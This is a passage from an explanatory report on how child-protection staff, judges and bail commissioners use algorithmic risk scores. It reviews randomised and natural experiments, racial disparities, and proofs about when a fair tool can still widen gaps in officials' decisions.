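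When the team's decision matched the rule, the researchers used the child's actual hospital record. When only the team's decision was to investigate, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the rule. When only the rule called for a visit, they tried a range of guesses about how much harm a visit prevents.

Even with these generous assumptions, the score alone did no better than teams using the score, as long as a visit reduces harm by less than one standard deviation. If visits reduce harm by more than that, the two perform about equally well. The study's abstract makes the stronger claim that people and algorithm together would outperform automation. The estimates for harm are in that direction, but the difference is not statistically significant.

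A second comparison bears on whether the agency should have required teams to investigate every child with the top score of 20. Without the tool, top-scoring children whom teams did not investigate went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a compulsory visit might have helped many of them. With the tool, the figure was only 0.1. Teams investigated about as many top-scoring children with the tool as without it, but the tool apparently made them better at choosing which ones. If so, compulsory investigation would have added many visits for little benefit.

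### A large racial result from a small group

Without the score, teams investigated Black children nearly twice as often as other children, even after the researchers accounted for predicted risk. The gap was widest among children with below-average scores, where teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children. When teams could see those low scores, they investigated Black children about as often as everyone else, with no detectable rise in harm.

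The trial included only 170 Black children, and after the researchers divided them by risk and access to the tool, some groups had as few as 23. Teams decide about siblings together, and the average report named more than two children, so a group of 23 may represent only about ten families. Across all Black children, the estimated fall in investigations was 13 percentage points, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure of.

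Harm also fell most among Black, Hispanic and low-income children and among girls, all of whom had experienced more harm to begin with. The estimates imply that the gaps between these children and others shrank by half or more, but they are also compatible with no change. An earlier version of the study reported a highly significant result for these gaps, but a problem with a statistical software command had caused it.

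Under the simulated score-only rule, many more Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated than under the teams' decisions. Keeping people in charge therefore seems to have spared some families extra investigation, and using the score seems to have protected other families from the teams' habits.

### Services that followed the score

A second trial, in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, also found benefits, but they arose in a different way. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Over 14 months and 4,752 child referrals, the trial randomised whether supervisors received a risk score with the usual case records.

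Supervisors who had the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services, but their decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes. Baron also told StateScoop that tools of this kind have not increased racial disparities in foster-care placement in his research.

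In Northampton, the score moved help towards the children it rated most at risk, as its designers would expect. In Colorado, high-scoring children received no more investigations than before, and the gain seems to have come from facts the teams noticed themselves.

An agency that wants to improve its tool should consider how staff use the score. If they give more help to children with higher scores, a more accurate score should do more good. If the score mainly prompts them to think about other facts, accuracy may matter less than whether they have useful information that the tool lacks. Adding the text of the new allegation to the Colorado tool might even backfire if teams then felt less need to discuss the allegation. Grimon and Mills suspect that leaving the text out helped because teams knew exactly what they had to judge themselves.

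The Northampton result also needs careful interpretation, because foster placement is a drastic step and an increase in placements is not in itself a benefit. Placement could reduce later reports about a child simply because the child no longer lives with the parents, even if the home was not dangerous.

### When the software showed the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County offers evidence on whether staff can tell when a score is wrong. For some time after the county introduced the AFST in August 2016, the software wrongly read some facts about families as zero. The score staff saw was usually close to the correct one but sometimes far from it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the hotline study that Angelova and colleagues cite, recalculated the scores afterwards and compared both versions with staff decisions.

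Staff took the tool into account. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its introduction, but a larger share of those investigations involved high-risk families afterwards. For reports that qualified for the tool's strongest warning, the investigation rate rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

They were also more likely to override the tool when it was wrong. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports that showed the strongest warning, but only 57 per cent of those that showed it by mistake, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. Of the families they visited, investigators then opened a case for more than half of those whose score should have been higher, compared with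 15 per cent of the others.

Staff could have produced this pattern without noticing that any score was wrong, because they could read the caller's account and the same records that the software had misread. A long history of abuse in those records would make them want to investigate whatever score they saw, and it would also make the correct score high. The study therefore shows that staff kept using their own reading of the case alongside the score. This limited the damage, but it would not have done so if the county had hidden the records from them.

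De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff could do this only because they had learned the job before the tool existed, in which case newer staff might rely on it too much. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examined the same fault and found no evidence that more experienced staff compensated better for wrong scores. It also found that exposure to the fault helped explain the racial gap in investigations.

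The tool in those years made two predictions, one of removal from home and one of another report, and displayed whichever was higher. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services later dropped the prediction of another report because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Staff who overrode a high score may sometimes have been rejecting that prediction rather than the prediction of removal.

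### What staff say when they see a score

Case files and notes leave out most of what people say about a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. Staff discussed 207 reports and spent about 12 minutes on each, including 3 on the family's history and 4.5 on the new report.

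When the score matched what a team already thought, staff said so and moved on. They had little use for scores in the middle of the scale. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called mid-range scores "useless". The screen also showed the chance of removal for each score, but nobody in the transcripts discussed those chances.

Teams may have misread the middle of the scale. The scores divide children into 20 ranked groups, so a 12 is near the middle of the ranking, but the chance of removal rises slowly at first and steeply at the end. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, even a child who scored 15 had only a 14 per cent chance of removal. A 12 there meant that removal was fairly unlikely, and a team that treated it as even odds was ignoring useful information.

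When a score surprised them, staff usually explained it away. They said the tool gave too much weight to old history or to parents' drinking, or did not account for a family already working with a counsellor. Some of these objections were sound, since the tool did not use the new report, but others were guesses, because few staff knew how it worked. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an unclear report of physical abuse but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16.

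Eiermann and colleagues also found no relationship between scores and decisions, and took this as confirmation that the tool rarely changed anyone's mind. But the Colorado trial found no relationship either, in a county where the tool apparently did change which children received a visit, so the lack of a relationship cannot confirm their conclusion. The transcripts are better evidence, though they come from one county, and staff knew that researchers were recording them.

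The timing of the score may explain why two Colorado counties with similar tools had different experiences. Douglas County told its teams to look at the score after they had discussed the case and reached a view, so they could challenge a score that surprised them. In the other trial, teams saw the score before they deliberated, so it could influence which questions they asked. Nobody has randomised the timing, so this explanation is a guess.

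Douglas County ran its own randomised trial, but it provides little evidence about children's safety. According to Grimon and Mills, the trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but the pandemic left it too small to detect effects on later outcomes. Families could also switch groups if they were reported again, which made the groups harder to compare.

### A score available only in the morning

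A technical limitation created a natural experiment in a large county in the western United States. From December 2021, teams that met in the morning could see a risk score, but afternoon teams could not. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses this difference to study the score's effect, drawing on about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023.

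Researchers concluded that the algorithm's risk score made child protection teams somewhat less likely to pursue low-risk reports, and more likely to choose an informal assessment over a formal investigation when they did pursue one. They found no effect on high-risk reports. The effects on low-risk reports faded over time, even though teams consulted the tool more often. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia also drifted back towards their old habits.

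Morning and afternoon teams saw different kinds of reports, partly because schools and hospitals call at different times of day, and this weakens the design. After the tool was introduced, morning teams pursued 48 per cent of reports and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average risk score was the same. To separate the tool's effect from ordinary differences between the sessions, researchers need to know how the sessions compared before December 2021, but the county's timestamps were too unreliable to show which earlier reports belonged to which session.

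Some of the results also conflict. When staff had used the tool, children were 3 percentage points less likely to be reported again within two years in one analysis, but 5 points more likely in another. Staff chose when to consult the score, so both figures may reflect the kinds of case they chose. The study is consistent with a small effect on low-risk families, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to adopt a tool.

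Vaithianathan helps develop these tools. Her research centre built the one tested in the Colorado trial and supplied Grimon and Mills with the scores and group assignments. The trial's main outcomes came from hospital records that the developers did not control, which offers some protection against bias.

### Why the results differ from the pretrial trials

A visit from an investigator can probably change more than a bail order can. Danser and colleagues estimated that cash bail alters the behaviour of about 5 per cent of defendants, so even a large change in bail orders would have prevented few arrests. An investigator may find an injury, arrange treatment for a parent or remove a child. Investigation teams, unlike judges, also work under a quota. A team that can investigate only 30 per cent of reports does more good whenever it visits a child who would otherwise come to harm instead of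 one who would have been fine.

The tools also differed in how much they added to what officials already knew. The PSA adds up nine facts, most of which a commissioner can read in the file in a minute. The child-protection tools condense hundreds of details about several people in a household, more than a team can absorb in the few minutes it has. The tool in the Colorado trial also did not use the new allegation, which only the team assessed, so the tool's information overlapped less with the team's.

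Colorado also had more room for improvement than Dane County. Before seeing the PSA's recommendations, Dane County's commissioners already agreed with them in 70 per cent of cases, and their own decisions produced fewer needless bail orders than following the PSA would have. Without a score, the Colorado teams had been passing over many of the children who would have scored highly and who later came to harm.

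Part of the difference could still be due to chance. Dane County's results are consistent with a fall in missed hearings of up to about 12 per cent, and Colorado's with a fall in injury visits much smaller than 21 per cent. If each tool really reduced its outcome by a tenth, chance could easily have made the estimated effect somewhat too small in Dane County and somewhat too large in Colorado.

### Who records the harm

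Researchers cannot observe maltreatment directly, so every study here relies on records made by people who also monitor families, such as hospital staff, who must report suspected abuse. A parent who has just had a visit from an investigator might avoid taking a child to hospital, so injury visits could fall even if injuries did not. Grimon and Mills checked for this and found no significant change in hospital visits overall or in less urgent visits. That is reassuring, but it does not rule out avoidance by parents who have hurt a child, because they have more reason to stay away than parents whose child has a fever.

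Records kept by the agency are harder to interpret. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) counted a decision to investigate in Allegheny County as accurate if the agency then took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. The first measure depends on the agency's own judgement of what it found, and the second on whether a teacher or neighbour happened to notice something and call.

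The Colorado trial did not clearly reduce later reports, the outcome that improved in Northampton. The estimated drop was 5 per cent, which could easily be chance. Reports from police fell by 12.5 per cent and reports from schools rose by 7.6 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The hospital records, however, suggested that children were safer. The two results may differ because counts of reports are a poor guide to safety, or because the hospital result was partly luck.

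Removal from home is the hardest outcome to interpret, because tools like the AFST predict it and the agency itself decides it. If a high score makes supervisors more willing to place a child in foster care, the prediction will come true more often, and the tool will look more accurate even if its scores are no better at identifying children in danger.

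## What a fair tool guarantees about decisions

Officials choose when to act on a score, so an accurate tool can leave outcomes unchanged. For the same reason, officials can treat two groups less equally than they did before a tool was introduced, even if their county has checked the tool's recommendations and found that they treat both groups equally.

### Four definitions of fairness

In this section, a "deserving" defendant is one who would return to court and commit no offence if released. The word refers only to future behaviour and implies no moral judgement. Four common definitions of fairness each require something different to be equal across groups.

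| Definition | What must be equal in every group |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of all defendants who get release |
| Equality of opportunity | The share of deserving defendants who get release |
| Equalised odds | The share of deserving defendants who get release, and also the share of undeserving ones who do |
| Predictive parity | The share of deserving people among those who get release |

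Researchers can apply any of these to a tool's recommendations or to an official's decisions.

The definitions conflict when base rates differ, that is, when one group has a larger share of deserving people. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in group A are deserving, compared with 80 of 100 in group B. In both groups, a tool recommends release for 80 per cent of the deserving and 40 per cent of the undeserving, so it satisfies equalised odds.

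| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving, release recommended | 40 | 64 |
| Undeserving, release recommended | 20 | 8 |
| Share of all defendants recommended for release | 60% | 72% |
| Share of those recommended who are deserving | 67% | 89% |

The tool fails demographic parity (60 against 72 per cent) and predictive parity (67 against 89 per cent). Most other numbers would give the same result. Let *p* be the deserving share of a group, *t* the share of deserving people recommended for release, and *f* the share of undeserving people recommended. The tool recommends release for a share *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*) of the group. If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, these shares match only when *t* = *f*, which means the tool cannot tell deserving people from undeserving ones. The odds that a recommended person is deserving are (*t*/*f*) × *p*/(1 − *p*), which also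 differ between the groups unless the tool never recommends an undeserving person.

Equality of opportunity requires less than equalised odds and can coexist with predictive parity, but the tool then treats undeserving people differently depending on their group. The tool could recommend release for 40 deserving and 10 undeserving people in group A, and for 64 deserving and 16 undeserving people in group B. In both groups, it would recommend release for 80 per cent of the deserving people, and 80 per cent of the people it recommended would be deserving. But it would also recommend release for 20 per cent of the undeserving people in group A and 80 per cent of those in group B.

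The best-known dispute about COMPAS was about this conflict. ProPublica's journalists found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been wrongly rated higher risk. Critics replied that the comparison ignored differences in base rates, and the tool's developer defended the tool by pointing to its predictive parity, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) recount in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*.

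The conflict would remain without the tool. CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a report on a workshop of computer scientists, economists and lawyers, points out that the same impossibility applies to any way of making decisions, including human judgment alone.

### From fair advice to fair decisions

If a tool's recommendations satisfy equality of opportunity, officials' decisions are guaranteed to satisfy it only when officials follow those recommendations. In most of the places where researchers have checked, officials do not always follow them. Commissioners in Dane County departed from a quarter of the recommendations they saw, and judges in Utah departed from half.

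Incomplete adherence does harm mainly when officials follow the tool more often for some people than for others. In violent felony cases, New York's judges followed release recommendations for 43 per cent of white people and 26 per cent of Black people. CCC also cites an online experiment by Green and Chen, in which participants were more likely to rate a defendant's risk above the tool's estimate if the defendant was Black.

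De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* that fairness is a property of decisions, because it concerns who receives benefits and burdens. On that view, a fair set of recommendations can at most help produce fair decisions, and whether it does depends on the official.

### Fair advice that widens a gap

Suppose an official working alone releases 50 per cent of deserving people in group A and 60 per cent in group B. One tool recommends release for 80 per cent of deserving people in each group, and a second tool for 55 per cent in each. Both tools satisfy equality of opportunity because their rates are the same for both groups. For now, assume that an official who follows a tool for a group adopts the tool's rate for that group.

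| Official follows the tool for | Release rates with the 80% tool (A / B) | Gap | Release rates with the 55% tool (A / B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 / 60 | 10 | 50 / 60 | 10 |
| Group A only | 80 / 60 | 20 | 55 / 60 | 5 |
| Group B only | 50 / 80 | 30 | 50 / 55 | 5 |
| Both groups | 80 / 80 | 0 | 55 / 55 | 0 |

(Rates are percentages of deserving people, and gaps are in percentage points.)

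An official who follows the first tool only when it favours someone from group B widens the gap from 10 points to 30. With the second tool, none of these patterns widens the gap.

Officials rarely follow a tool always or never, so let *a* and *b* be the shares of the two groups for whom the official follows the 80 per cent tool. Group B's release rate minus group A's is then

10 + 20*b* − 30*a*.

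If *a* and *b* are equal, the gap shrinks as the official follows the tool more often. It grows if the official follows the tool more than one and a half times as often for group B as for group A. With the 55 per cent tool, the gap is 10 − 5*a* − 5*b*, which always lies between 0 and 10.

### The conditions for a guarantee

Ge and colleagues call a tool compliance-robustly fair if the gap is never wider than when the official decides alone, no matter which of its recommendations the official follows. They prove exactly which tools have this property.

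Start with the simplest case, in which the only recorded fact is a person's group. Among deserving people, let the official alone release shares *H*(A) and *H*(B), with group B treated at least as well as group A. Let the tool recommend release for shares *T*(A) and *T*(B). The tool is compliance-robustly fair if and only if three conditions hold:

1. *T*(A) ≥ *H*(A), so the tool is no harsher than the official towards the worse-treated group.
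2. *T*(B) ≤ *H*(B), so it is no more lenient than the official towards the better-treated group.
3. The gap between *T*(A) and *T*(B), in either direction, is no larger than *H*(B) − *H*(A).

A tool that breaks any of these conditions can widen the gap between the two groups' release rates. If it breaks the first, an official who follows it only for group A lowers that group's rate. If it breaks the second, an official who follows it only for group B raises that group's rate. If it breaks the third, an official who follows it for everyone produces a gap larger than the original one.

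Now suppose that all three hold, and let *C*(A) and *C*(B) be the final release rates. Each final rate lies somewhere between the official's rate and the tool's, so *C*(A) is at least *H*(A) and *C*(B) is at most *H*(B). Hence

*C*(B) − *C*(A) ≤ *H*(B) − *H*(A).

The gap might also have reversed, with group A now ahead. But *C*(A) is at most *T*(A) and *C*(B) is at least *T*(B), so

*C*(A) − *C*(B) ≤ *T*(A) − *T*(B) ≤ *H*(B) − *H*(A),

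where the last step is the third condition. The gap therefore cannot grow in either direction, which completes the proof. It also covers officials who follow the tool at random or who average its view with their own, because their final rates still lie between the two.

For a tool with the same rate *T* in both groups, the conditions reduce to *H*(A) ≤ *T* ≤ *H*(B). In the example, any rate from 50 to 60 per cent is safe and 80 per cent is not.

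Real tools use other facts besides group membership, so the first two conditions must hold separately for each kind of record. Suppose that half of group A's deserving people have a prior conviction. Without the tool, the official releases 40 per cent of those with a conviction and 60 per cent of the others, an average of 50 per cent. The tool recommends releasing 30 per cent and 80 per cent, which is a higher average of 55 per cent. But if the official follows the tool only for people with convictions, the release rates are 30 and 60 per cent, and the group's average falls to 45 per cent.

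If an official already treats the groups equally, any recommendation that differs from the official's own decision for some kind of record could create a gap between the groups. The only compliance-robustly fair tool is therefore one that recommends what the official would have decided anyway, so it cannot offer useful advice.

### What the theorem leaves out

The guarantee depends on knowing how the official would decide alone. Developers have to estimate this from past cases, and Ge and colleagues show that if each estimated rate is off by up to *ε*, the gap may widen by up to 4*ε*. With errors of up to 2 percentage points, the 10-point gap in the example could reach 18 points.

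Private information is a bigger problem. The theorem holds however officials use a person's group and recorded facts to decide whether to follow the tool. It does not cover officials who base that choice on something they learn in the hearing, because the final rate can then fall outside the range between the official's own rate and the tool's.

An official using the supposedly safe 55 per cent tool might release anyone in group B whom either the tool or their own reading of the case favours. If the two judgements are independent among deserving people in that group, the official releases 60 per cent of them on their own reading and 55 per cent of the remaining 40 per cent because of the tool, or 82 per cent in all. If the official ignores the tool for group A, that group stays at 50 per cent, and the gap grows from 10 points to 32. Since officials usually have private information, a court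 could not rely on the theorem alone.

### Fair, robust and more accurate

A county would also like the tool to be more accurate than its officials, and a compliance-robustly fair tool usually can be. Ge and colleagues show that this is possible if the official treats one group worse than the other and is either too harsh on some people in that group or too lenient on some in the other. The tool can correct those errors without breaking the first two conditions.

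The problem arises when the tool must also be fair by itself. The proof uses an extreme example, illustrated here with numbers. Two groups are the same size, and the tool knows only which group each person belongs to. In group A, 10 per cent of people are deserving, and in group B, 90 per cent are. The official releases 5 per cent of group A and 90 per cent of group B. Decisions are more accurate when their average squared error is lower. A person's error is the difference between their chance of release and 1 if they are deserving, or 0 if they are not.

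| | Release rate, group A | Release rate, group B | Gap | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official alone | 5% | 90% | 85 | 0.091 |
| Most accurate tool | 10% | 90% | 80 | 0.090 |
| Most accurate tool with equal rates | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.250 |

The most accurate tool is compliance-robustly fair and slightly more accurate than the official, but it fails equality of opportunity by 80 points. Any tool that satisfies equality of opportunity must treat the groups identically here, because group membership is the only information it has, and it will be much less accurate than the official. So no tool here can satisfy equality of opportunity, be compliance-robustly fair and be at least as accurate as the official.

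This example proves only that the three aims can conflict. Its groups differ far more than real ones are likely to, and a real tool can use people's records to find deserving people in both groups. Ge and colleagues also prove that when the most accurate recommendations already satisfy equality of opportunity, a tool can meet all three aims if the official's error is of the correctable kind. They think this is unlikely in practice. Where the aims do conflict, they would give up the requirement that the tool be fair by itself, because people experience the decisions, not the recommendations.

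The problem also arises with fairness definitions other than equality of opportunity. In *Rethinking Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, a shorter version of the work, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024) prove that fair tools need not be robust for a broad class of fairness definitions, including demographic parity and equalised odds.

### A simulation with Virginia's judges

Ge and colleagues tested their approach on Virginia's sentencing records. They used 15,106 cases from before the state launched its risk tool in July 2002 to estimate when each judge would give a reduced sentence unaided. They used 7,327 cases from 2003 and 2004 to estimate when judges followed the tool. They then simulated what 170 judges would have done with three other tools.

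| Tool shown to judges | Accuracy compared with the judge alone | Racial gap compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's actual tool | Worse for nearly every judge | Wider for nearly every judge |
| Most accurate tool | Better overall | Wider for 54% of judges |
| Most accurate tool that satisfies equality of opportunity | Better on average, worse for 27% of judges | Narrower on average, wider for 14% of judges |
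| Compliance-robustly fair tool | Better for almost every judge | Narrower for almost every judge, slightly wider for 2 of 170 |

(The gap is between white and Black defendants who were not reconvicted within three years.)

In the third row, a tool that was fair by itself still widened the gap for about one judge in seven, which fits the argument about selective adherence. The researchers found that the 21 judges whose gaps grew under every tool except the robust one were more likely to accept advice more lenient than their own view when the defendant was white.

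The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers used the same estimates of each judge's unaided decisions to design the robust tool and to score it, so the theorem virtually ensured that the gap would not widen. Those estimates must be rough, because they are based on fewer than 90 earlier cases per judge on average, and real judges could have done worse than the simulated ones. The researchers also assumed that judges would follow a new tool in the same cases as the old one. The accuracy figures and the comparison between tools depend on that assumption, but the fairness guarantee does not.

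The result for Virginia's actual tool is also less favourable than that of Stevenson and Doleac, who found no evidence of a wider racial gap statewide. They compared the real sentences of eligible and ineligible defendants, whereas Ge and colleagues compared two sets of modelled decisions. Another weakness of the accuracy column is that every reduced sentence is counted as a belief that the person was low-risk, so a judge who reduced a sentence out of mercy would count as having misjudged the risk.

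### What the guarantee costs

A compliance-robustly fair tool guarantees only that the fairness gap will be no larger than if the official decided alone. If the gap is 30 points without the tool and the official ignores the tool's recommendations, the gap stays at 30 points, which still meets the guarantee.

The second condition is more troubling because it prevents the tool from being more lenient than the official towards the better-treated group. In the example with rates of 50 and 60 per cent, a robust tool can never recommend release for more than 60 per cent of deserving people in group B. If the tool could safely identify 80 per cent of them, the guarantee would leave an additional 20 per cent in jail.

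The 55 per cent tool is worse still, since an official who follows it fully lowers group B's rate from 60 to 55. A tool set at 60 per cent for both groups is just as robust and lowers neither group's rate. But if the groups are the same size, more deserving people go free with the 80 per cent tool, even at its most unequal. When the official follows that tool only for group B, 65 per cent of all deserving people go free, compared with at most 60 per cent under the 60 per cent tool. Group A's rate stays at 50 while group B's rises to 80, so group A does no worse in absolute terms, and someone who cares mainly about needless detention might prefer the tool that widens the gap.

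Others will object that a public tool should not benefit only the group already treated better. That is reasonable, and the theorem doesn't establish which of the two positions is right. It shows what a county must give up to be certain that the gap won't grow.

In the Virginia simulation, for example, the robust tool copied the judges' existing treatment of white women aged 40 to 50 who had a previous offence, a new drug offence and a guideline recommendation of prison. A more lenient recommendation for these women could have widened the racial gap, because judges might have followed it for them but not for Black women with the same record.

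The robust tool may also have to use race. Suppose an official treats group A worse overall but is more lenient towards group A among people with one kind of record. The first two conditions then require the tool to recommend release more often for group A than for group B among people with that record, which it could not do without access to race. Developers deliberately kept race out of the PSA, and a court would probably face legal objections if its tool gave different recommendations for two people with identical records because of their race.

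### Hiding group membership from the tool

Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, argue that leaving race or gender out of a tool can make decisions less fair when the final decision belongs to a biased person who has information the tool lacks.

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows why. An official must estimate people's maths scores. Men average 62 and women 58, but the official believes the averages are 70 and 50. The tool can report one average for everyone (60, if there are equal numbers of men and women) or a separate average for each gender. Suppose the official gives equal weight to the tool's figures and their own beliefs.

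The joint average of 60 matches what the official already thinks about people in general, so the official continues to estimate 70 for men and 50 for women. With separate averages, the official moves halfway towards the truth, to 66 for men and 54 for women.

| Who makes the estimate | Gap if the tool ignores gender | Gap if the tool uses gender |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 0 | 4 |
| Official advised by the tool | 20 | 12 |

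Hiding gender would remove the gap if the tool decided alone. When the tool advises this official, hiding gender leaves a gap of 20 points, although a gap of 12 was possible. An auditor who looked only at the tool would therefore choose the version that leads to more unequal decisions.

More generally, let *m* be the true gap, *k* the gap the official believes in, and *w* the weight the official gives to the tool. With separate averages, the gap in the official's estimates is (1 − *w*)*k* + *wm*. With a joint average, it stays at *k*. Hiding gender therefore produces a larger gap than separate averages do if the official exaggerates a real difference (*k* > *m*). If the official believes there is no difference, separate averages introduce one into the estimates, while hiding gender keeps them equal.

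It also matters whether the bias is a mistaken belief. CCC distinguishes statistical discrimination, in which people use group membership to guess at something they cannot see, from taste-based discrimination, in which they dislike the group. Accurate averages can correct an exaggerated guess, but an official who marks women down by 10 points out of dislike could accept every figure from the tool and still subtract the 10 points.

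### An experiment with maths scores

To test the idea, Gillis and colleagues registered an experiment in November 2022 with a planned sample of 1,250 US adults recruited online. Participants estimated the maths performance of men and women, with averages to help them. Three kinds of advice used separate averages for men and women, and each was paired with a control that pooled the genders. The researchers predicted that separate averages would raise participants' estimates for women relative to men. Under the model, this would happen if participants overestimated the gap in men's favour.

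In a talk with the same title, Gillis (2025) reported that the experiment supported the idea that leaving protected characteristics out of a decision aid can have unintended consequences for fairness. Excluding group information may fail to reduce disparities and may increase them "in certain contexts". Judging strangers' maths scores is very different from setting bail, so the experiment is best read as showing only that the effect in the model can occur.

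### What an audit of the tool still establishes

An audit of a tool's recommendations shows how fair decisions would be if officials always followed them. This is close to what happens where officials hardly ever override the tool, as with Spain's VioGén ratings or the profiles in Polish job centres.

The audit is also informative when officials follow a tool only some of the time, provided they do so equally often in each group and for reasons unrelated to how the person would behave. If they follow it for a share *s* of people, the final gap is (1 − *s*) times the official's unaided gap plus *s* times the tool's gap, with both measured in the same direction. If an official's unaided gap is 10 points, following a fair tool half the time reduces the gap to 5 points, while following a tool with a 20-point gap half the time raises it to 15. The audit measures the tool's gap, but the county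 still has to find out the official's unaided gap and whether officials follow the tool more often for one group than another.

A tool that fails a fairness audit can still make decisions fairer. A tool with a 4-point gap between groups fails equality of opportunity, but if officials with a 10-point gap follow it to the same extent for each group, their decisions become more equal. CCC cites a study by Cowgill in which software for screening job applications reduced discrimination against candidates from non-traditional backgrounds. An auditor has to compare a tool with the people whose decisions it would influence to learn whether it makes those decisions less fair.

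Even the tool's audit result depends on who counts as deserving. Because of selective labels, auditors must either leave out people in jail or guess how they would have behaved if released. For everyone else, auditors generally rely on arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that reliable figures exist only for who gets arrested, not for who commits crimes. Suppose police arrest people in one group for minor conduct that they overlook in another. Auditors would then class those people as undeserving and leave them out of the equality of opportunity test, so a tool could pass even if it recommended detaining all of them.

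## Racial and economic disparities where scores are in use

Decisions can be unequal even when a tool gives everyone with the same score the same advice. In Kentucky, a recommendation to release people without money bail seems to have widened the gap between Black and white defendants. In Allegheny County, the racial gap in child-protection investigations narrowed after staff received a score. Separating the points at which a gap can arise helps explain how tools can have such different effects.

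### Where a gap can arise

In Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, Black defendants averaged 6.4 points on the state's 24-point risk checklist and white defendants averaged 5.3, according to a 2024 version of Albright's study. If judges had followed every recommendation, they would therefore have released a smaller share of Black defendants than white defendants without money bail.

Poverty could raise the score directly. The checklist added 2 points for anyone without a verified local address for the past year, and 1 point for anyone without a verified means of support. Suppose two people each have a pending case (7 points), a prior misdemeanour conviction (2) and a past failure to appear (2). The one with a settled home and a job scores 11, which is moderate risk, and is recommended for release without money bail. The one with neither scores 14, which is high risk, and gets no recommendation.

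An official may also follow the same advice more often for one group than for another. New York's judges followed release recommendations less often for Black people than for white people, but citywide figures don't show whether individual judges treated the two groups differently.

A racial gap can appear even if no official treats the groups differently, because some officials follow a tool more than others and the groups may be unevenly spread among those officials. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants all have the same score and the same recommendation for release. Before the recommendation, judges in two counties released 30 per cent of each group. Afterwards, judges in County A release 50 per cent of each group, while judges in County B ignore the advice.

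| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in County A (50% released) | 800 | 200 |
| Number in County B (30% released) | 200 | 800 |
| Released in both counties together | 460 (46%) | 340 (34%) |

Every judge treats Black and white defendants alike, yet a gap of 12 percentage points has opened where there was none.

Let *w* and *b* be the shares of white and Black defendants who live in County A, and let *r*(A) and *r*(B) be the rise in each county's release rate. The white release rate then changes, relative to the Black rate, by

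(*w* − *b*) × (*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

which here is (0.8 − 0.2) × (20 − 0), or 12 points. The gap would stay at zero if the groups were evenly spread across the counties or if both counties responded equally. If County B had responded more, the gap would have opened in favour of Black defendants.

### Kentucky's lenient advice

Albright first reported a racial effect of Kentucky's 2011 bail law in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). Judges overrode the release recommendation more often for Black defendants rated moderate risk than for similar white defendants. The Intercept (2020) brought this finding to a wider audience.

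The 2024 version of Albright's later study measures the effect more carefully. It repeats the comparison between high-risk defendants and the rest, once for white defendants (about 119,000 cases) and once for Black defendants (about 23,000).

| People rated low or moderate risk | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released without money bail before the law | 31% | 30% |
| Rise due to the law, in percentage points | 17.5 | 9.4 |
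| Rise as a share of those not already released this way | 25% | 13% |

(The last row is the rise divided by the share of people who would otherwise have faced money bail.)

The law helped both Black and white defendants, but it helped white defendants almost twice as much. Albright estimates the difference at 8.0 points, with a standard error of 3.5, so the true figure could plausibly be from 1 to 15 points. White defendants also benefited more than Black defendants with the same score. Before the law, Black and white defendants with the same score had fared about equally, and at a few scores Black defendants had done better. Among defendants rated high risk, for whom there was no recommendation, there was no consistent racial gap before or after the law.

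Differences in scores explain only part of the statewide gap. If every bail decision had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. In practice, they were 9.3 points less likely.

Individual judges could have treated Black and white defendants differently even though they did not see them. The forms judges had at the time listed race, according to Albright, and a name or county could also suggest it.

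Most of the gap, however, seems to have come from differences between judges. When Albright accounted for how each judge responded to the law, the 8-point difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5 per cent of defendants are Black, while in a few, more than 30 per cent are. For every additional 10 percentage points of Black defendants in a judge's caseload, the judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points smaller.

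Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have expected the recommendation to give them less political protection if a release went badly. That would fit the idea that Kentucky's judges followed the advice partly to avoid blame. But the more racially mixed places also tended to be more urban. Once Albright controlled for whether a county was rural, the link between judges' responses and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant. City judges may have responded less because they had heavier caseloads, saw more serious cases or were used to doing things their own way.

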